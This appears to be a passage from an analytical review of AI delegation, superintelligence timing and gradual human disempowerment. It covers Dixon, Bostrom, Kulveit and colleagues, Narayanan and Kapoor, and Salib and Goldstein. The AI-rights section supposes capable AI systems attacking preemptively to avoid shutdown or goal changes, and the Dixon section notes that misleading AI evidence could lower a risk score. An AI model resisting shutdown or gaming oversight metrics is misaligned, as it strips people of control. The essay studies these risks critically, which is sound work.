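Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, models a decision inside one organisation: how much weight to give an AI's recommendation compared with an independently validated method. The organisation acts on

*u* = α*u*ᴬᴵ + (1 − α)*u*ᴿᵉᶠ

where *u*ᴬᴵ is the AI's recommendation, *u*ᴿᵉᶠ is the older method's and α is the AI's share of authority, from 0 to 1. If the AI would put 80 per cent of a fund into shares, the older method would put in 40 per cent, and α is 0.25, the fund puts in 50 per cent.

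The organisation estimates which conditions it faces and updates the estimate by Bayes' rule, which multiplies the earlier probability of each condition by the strength of the new evidence for it. Suppose it thought a normal market 80 per cent likely and a crisis 20 per cent likely, and the AI's evidence now favours a crisis by 70 to 30. The products are 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 for a normal market and 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 for a crisis, so the chance of a crisis rises to 0.14/(0.24 + 0.14), or 37 per cent.

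Dixon then calculates a warning score called Belief-at-Risk:

BaR = *H*(1 + *D*)*C*

*H* measures uncertainty, from 0 for certainty to 1 when every condition is equally likely. *D* measures how sharply the estimate has just changed, and *C* is the expected loss. If the loss is 1 in a normal market and 10 in a crisis, the new evidence raises the score from about 2.0 to 4.4. The organisation chooses α to balance the value of the AI's advice against several penalties, one of which is α multiplied by this score. Other things equal, a higher score never increases the AI's authority and better evidence never reduces it, but the AI cannot gain authority merely by reporting more confidence.

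In simulations, Dixon's policy scored best when the AI was fragile, improving or already good. When the AI was persistently poor, a simpler rule that quickly returned to the older method did better. The scores use the paper's own definition of success, which includes penalties for relying on AI under high risk.

The warning score is flawed because it multiplies by uncertainty. An organisation that has been 99 per cent sure of a crisis for a while scores only about 0.8, less than in the calm market. An AI that gives strong but wrong evidence could therefore lower the score. The blend also suits investments better than single actions such as deleting a database, which have no workable halfway version. For such actions, an organisation would need separate permissions of the kind Weber and Taneja propose.

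### Bostrom's argument for speed

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and he expects superintelligence to cure disease and reverse ageing. He considers only the effects on people alive now.

His simplest test compares launching immediately with never launching. An average person has about 40 years left. If medicine kept everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, about 0.07 per cent a year, life expectancy would be around 1,400 years. With *P* as the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy if

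(1 − *P*) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any *P* below about 97 per cent. The result is very sensitive to the size of the benefit. If people could expect 60 years instead of 1,400, the limit would be 33 per cent. If they valued later years less, at a discount rate of 3 per cent, his formulas give a limit of 44 per cent even with the 1,400 years.

A launch can also wait while researchers make the system safer. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate now (1/40), *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and *r* the yearly rate at which safety work reduces *P*. Without discounting, the best moment is when *P* has fallen to

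(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

If *P* starts at 50 per cent, that gives:

| Yearly reduction in the risk | Risk at the best launch date | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | none |
| 5% | 32% | 9 years |
| 20% | 10% | 7 years |
| 50% | 3% | 4 years |

Waiting reduces the risk too little to justify the deaths in the meantime if safety improves very slowly, and a short wait is enough if it improves very fast. In the 5 per cent case, waiting 50 years would cut the risk to about 4 per cent, but 71 per cent of the people now alive would have died by then.

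His fuller model separates the time before superintelligence is technically possible from a deliberate pause afterwards. He expects safety work to go fastest just after the system exists, when researchers can study it and use it to help them. So the best plan is often to reach the capability quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment, which he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". During the pause, developers would test the system and launch sooner if it passed. The tests in his model can identify a terrible system but can barely distinguish a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one.

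Bostrom also warns that a badly designed pause could backfire. Development could move to military or secret projects, or computing power could build up and cause a dangerous jump when the pause ended. He says his analysis does not by itself support any policy.

The plan depends heavily on the final pause. A company that has just reached the capability faces the greatest commercial and military pressure to use it, and Bostrom notes that the leading developers are only months apart. If nobody can guarantee the pause, moving quickly towards the capability is much riskier than his best case implies.

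### Objections about consent, future people and many deaths

A patient agrees to surgery, whereas a company or government would launch superintelligence on behalf of everyone, including people who would refuse. People's interests also conflict. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 5 per cent a year, then under Bostrom's formula the best time to launch is in about 15 years for a person with 60 years left to live, and immediately for a person with 9 years left. He recognises this conflict and argues that giving extra weight to the worst off, including the old and the sick, would favour an earlier launch. His argument is a reason to count their interests, but it does not give anyone the right to risk other people's lives without asking them.

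Leaving out future people matters even more, because human extinction would prevent every later generation from existing. A view that counts those generations can justify a very long delay for a small reduction in risk. Bostrom made that point in 2003 and presents the new paper as only one part of a full assessment. But people alive now also care what happens after them, and his formula leaves out the preference of anyone who would give up years of life so that humanity continues.

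The averages can also hide a terrible trade, in which a few very long lives make up for many deaths. At a 97 per cent risk, the expected lifespan is 42 years, slightly more than 40. Bostrom notes that *P* can also stand for the expected share of people who die. The test would then approve a launch certain to kill 97 people in 100 so that the other three could live for 1,400 years. He could reply that sharing a risk is fairer than sacrificing particular people. That helps with fairness, but if the shared risk goes wrong, nobody survives. He also tries giving less value to each additional year of life, which makes the model more cautious. With a typical figure from health economics for this adjustment, the highest risk the simplest test accepts falls only to about 93 per cent.

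The test also assumes that everyone receives the treatment. If a tenth of people lived for 1,400 years and the rest still had 40, the average would be 176 years and the test would allow a risk of up to 77 per cent. Nine in ten people would then bear the risk of the launch without living any longer.

### The case for automating everything

The founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, make a broader case for speed in their 2025 essay *The Future of AI Is Already Written*. They argue that societies have little control over which technologies appear. Their evidence is that inventors often make the same discovery independently once the earlier steps are in place, and that separate civilisations developed many of the same tools. They expect companies and countries that fully automate work to outcompete those that keep people in it, so they think the only real choice is whether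 to bring full automation about sooner or wait for others to do it. They also think full automation is desirable because it could make goods abundant and speed up medical progress.

The argument is stronger about whether AI will be adopted than about how fast. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, every sector eventually adopts the technology, but waiting decades is still best. Governments also influence how a technology is adopted, even when they cannot prevent its invention. In November 2026, for example, California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways but let them keep carrying passengers on city streets. The founders could answer that a local ban merely sends development elsewhere. That competitive pressure is real for AI research, but it is much weaker for decisions where a state can set its own rules, such as who may renew a prescription in Utah.

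To support their claim that automation is desirable, they also need to explain who receives the gains. When Taiwan's stock exchange moved to continuous trading, the market as a whole improved, but some small investors lost more. Full automation could produce far more wealth and still leave people without wages worse off, unless they own investments or receive reliable public support. Arranging that support takes time, which is another reason to care about the pace of automation.

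### Which assumptions drive the disagreement

| Model | Decision | How people learn about harm | Can they undo the decision? | Main cost of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Lensman | Adopt a technology across sectors | By waiting | In some sectors | Lost output |
| Gans | Adopt a technology in two periods | By using it | Tries both cases | Lost output and evidence |
| Guerreiro and colleagues | Release a product | By testing it on some people | Mostly yes | Lost use of the product |
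| Dixon | Share authority within an organisation | From new evidence and past reliability | Yes, at each decision | Lost value from good advice |
| Bostrom | Launch superintelligence | From safety research and tests | No | Deaths of people now alive |

Much of the difference between Bostrom and the economists comes from how much harm delay does in their models. In Acemoglu and Lensman's slower-growth example, a sector that has waited ten years produces about 6 per cent less than it could have. In Bostrom's model, 22 per cent of the people now alive die in those ten years. His figure is relevant only to an AI system that would prevent most of those deaths. A company cannot use his argument to justify automating its customer service, where delay means losing some money and convenience.

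Two people who agree on the facts can reach opposite conclusions about an AI launch if they disagree about whose interests count. If both believe the launch has a 30 per cent chance of killing everyone, one who counts only the present generation might approve it, while one who also counts future generations might refuse. More safety research could lower that risk, but it would not settle whose interests should count.

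Reversibility is the assumption that organisations can do most to change. If every sector could switch back after a disaster, η would be zero in Acemoglu and Lensman's formula, and each sector should adopt the new technology as soon as it became more productive than the old one. Cutting the share of sectors that would be stuck from half to a quarter raises the share that should have adopted the slower-growing technology after 30 years from 29 to 73 per cent. An organisation that wants to delegate quickly therefore has a reason to pay for separate backups, trained staff and a working older system, even though these reduce the savings from automation.

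## The argument that gradual delegation can still cost people control

Backups and trained staff can help an organisation take back a task from AI. They offer less protection if thousands of organisations each hand over tasks for good reasons, until the economy and the government no longer depend much on human work. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could permanently lose control in this way, even if AI never improved suddenly and no AI system tried to seize power.

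### The argument in six steps

1. Economies, governments and cultures mostly give people what they want, though imperfectly and not automatically.
2. People keep these institutions on course in two ways. They steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. They also do the work, so the institutions need them to be reasonably healthy, educated and cooperative.
3. As AI replaces human work, both kinds of influence weaken.
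4. Where an institution already rewards something harmful, such as addictive products, AI pursues the reward more effectively.
5. A loss of influence in one area causes losses in others. A firm that no longer needs workers can, for example, spend more on lobbying.
6. If the losses add up, people can no longer command resources or change outcomes, and may eventually be unable to meet their basic needs.

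The second step is the least familiar, because no society has ever managed without human work. Kulveit and colleagues note that pay for labour has made up around 60 per cent of the US economy for over a century. Firms pay people because they need their work, and people spend the money on things they want. Governments also need people. Even a dictator depends on police officers and soldiers, who can refuse an order. Many states expanded schooling and political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and willing recruits.

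People could end up richer than today but with little say in what happens. In a more severe outcome, they would compete with AI systems for land and energy and be unable to afford necessities.

### A state that lives on automated firms

Suppose a government raises €100 billion a year, with €80 billion from taxes on people's wages and spending and €20 billion from taxes on company profits. Firms replace workers with AI because AI costs less and does not require payroll taxes or safety rules. Twenty years later, the government raises €200 billion a year, with €160 billion from automated firms and €40 billion from people.

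Most citizens may be better off at this point. The government pays everyone an income from the new revenue, and AI assesses taxes and does much of the policing with fewer errors than officials made. But people have lost bargaining power. A month-long general strike would once have cost the treasury a twelfth of €80 billion, or 6.7 per cent of its revenue, and more as companies shut down. Now it would cost 1.7 per cent, and the automated firms would keep running. Those firms could put four-fifths of the revenue at risk by threatening to leave.

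When the firms and residents want the same land or electricity, the government therefore has a financial reason to favour the firms. Universities start to look like an expense, since graduates no longer pay for much of the budget. The firms can also spend their profits on political campaigns and on the media that people rely on to judge the government. If citizens protest, the government does not need to persuade human police officers to stop them, and it can threaten to cut the income they live on.

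Kulveit and colleagues call this last problem a shifted burden. Paying people from AI profits makes up for their loss of economic power, but it also makes them more dependent on a state that needs them less.

The argument about culture follows the same pattern but has less evidence. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an idea that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems that write and spread material could weaken that limit. An early and mostly harmless case is "Sydney", a volatile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. News stories and posts about it entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting can now get other companies' models to imitate it.

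### Why approving each step does not protect against the sum

Staged permission tests whether an AI system performs a task well enough. The tax software in the example could pass every such test, because the harm comes from no longer needing the people it replaced, and error rates don't measure that.

Reviewers could miss a gradual loss of control even if they looked for it. Suppose a rule blocks any change that reduces people's influence by more than 5 per cent, and each proposed change reduces it by 3 per cent. Every change passes, yet after 30 of them people have 40 per cent of their original influence, and after 50 they have 22 per cent. Real influence can't be measured this exactly, but the same loss goes unnoticed whenever reviewers compare each change with the previous step instead of the starting point. A limit on the total reduction would help, but each firm or ministry approves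 only its own changes, so nobody is responsible for the total.

The losses also interact. Automating the police matters more once strikes no longer work, because officers who might refuse an order were one of the remaining checks. Each step also gets harder to reverse as delegation spreads. An office can replace its AI with experienced staff while other offices still employ such people, but not once people have stopped training for work they expect AI to do.

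Competition also discourages ordinary firms from stopping alone, just as it discourages AI companies and armed forces.

### Whether owners and voters would keep control

People would still formally own the firms and elect the government. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that ownership is enough to keep people in control. They cite the English landed aristocracy, which was rich when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs as the economy changed quickly. But the aristocracy lost that power to other people, over generations, and many families stayed wealthy. Ownership also wouldn't protect people who have no shares.

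Votes are a better defence, because they do not depend on what a person contributes. Pensioners pay less tax than workers in most democracies, yet politicians court them. Kulveit and colleagues reply that elections could continue while politicians relied on AI to tell them which laws to pass and even what existing law meant. Another reason for doubt is a 2014 study of 1,779 US policy questions, in which political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page found that average citizens had little influence when economic elites or organised interests disagreed with them, though other researchers dispute their interpretation.

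The best real-world comparison is with rentier states, countries that live mainly on oil or similar income. Their governments tend to be less accountable to citizens because they collect little tax from them and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. Norway found large oil reserves in 1969 and remained a strong democracy. It already had robust institutions, and it saved much of the money in a fund while continuing to tax its citizens heavily. Oil revenue therefore need not destroy a democracy, but Norway still relied on its people's taxes and work, so its example doesn't show what happens when a state can do without them.

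Robodebt complicates the argument because it shows that a government's dependence on its people does not always protect individuals. Australia relied on its citizens' taxes, and human officials ran the scheme, but the government still pursued false debts for more than four years. A court case eventually ended the practice, which suggests that legal rights can matter as much as economic usefulness.

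### Whether aligned AI would solve the problem

Kulveit and colleagues argue that society as a whole could drift away from what people want even if each AI system obeyed its own user. This is their response to the objection that AI systems might defend people's interests better than people could, if they reliably did what people wanted. A company's AI might faithfully lobby for the company, and a ministry's AI might faithfully cut costs.

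Another proposal is to give individuals AI delegates that would argue for them and keep up with fast negotiations. Delegates would help people who lose out because they lack time or expertise, but would help less where the other side no longer needs anything from those people, since even an excellent negotiator would then have little to offer. Wealthier people could probably also afford better delegates.

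### Whether past automation is a guide

Earlier machines made people more productive or took over narrow tasks, and workers moved to other tasks. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could eventually do those too. A person using a calculator still has to decide what to calculate, but AI systems can increasingly make that decision as well as do the arithmetic.

Employment figures do not yet show this. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine-learning conference in July, Narayanan (2026) pointed out that the number of radiologists has grown in the decade since the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted that they would soon be unnecessary. Employment of translators has been roughly stable, even though AI translation was nearly as good as human translation almost ten years ago. This may be because people often buy more of a service when it becomes cheaper.

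This is good evidence against an early collapse of employment, but it doesn't show what will happen later. In Kulveit and colleagues' simplified model, wages rise while AI takes over some tasks, then collapse shortly before AI can do every task. Healthy wages today are consistent with both that model and a future in which people always find new work.

### Whether people would push back

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, August 2026) objects that the argument includes only feedback that makes the problem worse. People who see their influence shrinking may organise, strike or vote for limits, and their fear of what AI will do can change politics before the technology arrives. Jedlička borrows an image from the historian Alex Roland, in which a technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it.

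The earlier cases partly support him. Utah's doctors objected to the prescription pilot and the state tightened its requirements, while California's regulator took Waymo's cars off the freeways. But in both cases, the objectors worked through institutions that still needed their expertise or answered to voters. Kulveit and colleagues also expect resistance to weaken as limits reduce profits more, because firms then have more reason to evade them. Pushback is therefore likely to work best early, when people have more influence and the limits reduce profits less.

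A theory that predicts prosperity first and disempowerment later is also hard to disprove while the prosperity lasts. Kulveit and colleagues concede that nobody has a good external standard for measuring how well whole institutions serve people. That is a reason to treat their conclusion as a possibility to monitor. Their argument does not establish how likely it is.

### AI as Normal Technology

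Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect people to remain in control. Their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, compares AI with electricity and the internet, which changed society enormously but slowly. They distinguish between inventing new methods, building products on them, and the stage in which people adopt those products and reorganise their work. The last stage takes decades. Factories got the main benefits of electricity only after about 40 years, when owners redesigned whole buildings around electric power instead of just replacing their steam engines.

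On this view, a growing share of human work will consist of controlling AI. Narayanan and Kapoor would prepare for accidents and misuse mainly by building resilience, society's ability to absorb a failure and recover. They warn that drastic measures against a superintelligence could make matters worse if AI is an ordinary technology, for example by increasing inequality.

Slow change gives people time to notice a problem, but it does not rebut the argument that people can lose control gradually. The main disagreement is about whether a person using AI will keep outperforming AI alone. In his keynote, Narayanan called this a race that people can win. Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of experiments and found that adding a person made results worse where the AI was already more accurate, which gives some reason for doubt. If that became normal, firms would get worse results by keeping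 people in control, and somebody would have to require them to do so.

The position shifted in 2026. The original essay held that keeping control "does not require drastic policy interventions or technical breakthroughs". In July, Narayanan defended the framework "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as one caused by AI that improves itself. He still expected adaptation to take decades, partly because agents remain unreliable. His team found that accuracy rose sharply over about two years of models from three companies, while reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points.

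In the keynote, Narayanan thought language models were nowhere near making the surprising connections behind great scientific discoveries, a view that has aged badly. In November, The Economist's *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026) reported that AI had resolved the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians can check a proof, so the result fits his view that AI does best where answers are verifiable, but it weakens the case for doubting AI's creativity in such fields.

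Also in November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation called STABL in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They still expect human and organisational change to set the pace, but now write that institutions need "serious reforms" and that resilience, the most neglected defence, must become central. They also plan to measure progress towards self-improving AI. In their first test of open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the papers AI agents wrote.

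These changes bring them closer to Kulveit and colleagues than the titles suggest. Narayanan describes a future in which AI owns and runs companies as "already dystopian", whether or not the AI is aligned, and calls for policy and politics to prevent it. He also warns researchers against handing over tasks they have not mastered, because they may lose what skill they have and then depend on AI even more. The remaining dispute is about how hard it will be to prevent such a future, and Narayanan's confidence depends on institutions that he and his colleagues say need reform.

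### Legal rights for AI systems

Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, propose almost the opposite remedy in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024). They worry about open conflict with highly capable AI systems that have goals of their own. People could switch such systems off or change their goals at any time, which would give the systems a reason to strike first. Salib and Goldstein would let the systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can, so that both sides would have something to lose from a conflict.

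In a simple game with invented numbers, two sides each choose whether to attack or keep the peace. Each gets 3 if both keep the peace and 1 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 5 and the victim gets 0. Each side therefore does better by attacking, whatever the other does. If peace also allows ten years of trade worth 2 a year to each side, keeping the peace with a peaceful partner brings 23, compared with 5 for attacking. Attacking is still the best response to an attack, so trade makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it.

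The proposal depends on people having something to sell. If trade with people were worth only 0.1 a year to the AI systems, ten years of peace would be worth 4 to those systems, and attacking would again be the better option for them. Economists would answer that people can find work even if AI is better at everything, because AI gains by concentrating on what it does best. But that work may not pay enough to live on if running another copy of the AI costs very little.

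Giving AI systems property rights could also speed up people's gradual loss of influence. Kulveit and colleagues suggest restricting AI ownership of assets, because systems that earn and invest could come to control a growing share of the economy. A legislature could try to get some of the benefits of both granting and restricting rights by allowing AI systems to make contracts while capping what they own and banning them from funding politics. But the caps would reduce what the systems gain from peace, and a system able to threaten people might also be able to evade the caps. The case for such rights is weak for present AI systems, which companies own and control.

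### What people want to hand over and keep

People's own wishes are another guide to where delegation should stop. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI. Each rated nine of 45 tasks, one from each of nine areas of life. The main question was how much of a task they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it, from 0 (none) to 4 (all).

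Travel (2.40) and communication (2.37) scored highest, and mental health and emotional support scored lowest (1.51). People wanted no automation in 32 per cent of the mental health ratings, compared with 10 per cent for travel. Across all areas, they chose full automation in 15 per cent of ratings and no automation in 16 per cent. They trusted a human worker and a human-AI team about equally, and an AI alone less.

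Many participants wanted an AI to do most of the work and leave them the decision. One would let it find times for an appointment but wanted it to "ask for my approval before confirming". Wheeler and colleagues call this bounded autonomy and present it as a recurring preference, but their own count supports that less clearly. Of the 2,156 written answers they could classify, 66 per cent asked for help or collaboration and 48 per cent asked the AI to act for them, with some overlap. Only 9 per cent explicitly asked to keep review, approval or a similar form of control, though others may have taken it for granted.

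People wanted to delegate more to AI if they trusted it, expected to save money or had already used it for the same task. They wanted to delegate less if they feared that life would become less fulfilling. The link with earlier use fits the idea that delegating once makes people more willing to delegate again, although people who like delegating may have started sooner. The participants were also unusually familiar with AI and judged imagined agents, so people might choose differently after a serious mistake.

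The survey covers private choices, but Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with a collective effect. Someone may sensibly let an AI book her flights without wanting a society in which travel companies, tax offices and newspapers no longer need people, and a question about a single task cannot reveal that preference.

### Measuring and protecting human influence

Kulveit and colleagues propose measures for each area:

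| Area | Possible measures |
|---|---|
| Economy | Labour's share of national income, AI's own share, major company decisions made mainly by AI, AI spending that nobody supervises |
| Culture | Share of widely read or watched material that AI created, how many people have close relationships with AI |
| State | Complexity of new laws, AI's role in courts, policymaking and security, how far democratic procedures change outcomes |

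Some of these measures would be easy to misread. For example, a manager who approves every AI recommendation without reading it would count as a human decision-maker. Governments could more directly measure what would happen if people withheld their cooperation. In the earlier example, the cost of a month-long strike fell from 6.7 to 1.7 per cent of government revenue, which would have been a warning even while incomes rose. Governments could also record how often public consultation changes AI-drafted policies, and how long it would take an agency to get a service running without AI.

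The proposed protections include mandatory human oversight of critical decisions, limits on AI autonomy in some fields, and higher taxes on AI revenue to support people and pay for human participation. Kulveit and colleagues call such limits stopgaps, because countries that refuse them may grow richer and more powerful. Kulveit and colleagues also want laws that are easier to understand, democratic procedures that are faster and more representative, and research into keeping whole institutions aligned with human interests. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the gradual loss of human control.

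The way a government shares AI wealth may matter as much as the amount. Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, but in 2016 the governor cut the payment by about half, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. If citizens instead owned shares in automated firms, with constitutional protection, their income would be harder to withdraw than a yearly payment. The government would need to grant these shares early, while it still relied on citizens for most of its revenue and they had the power to insist on receiving them.
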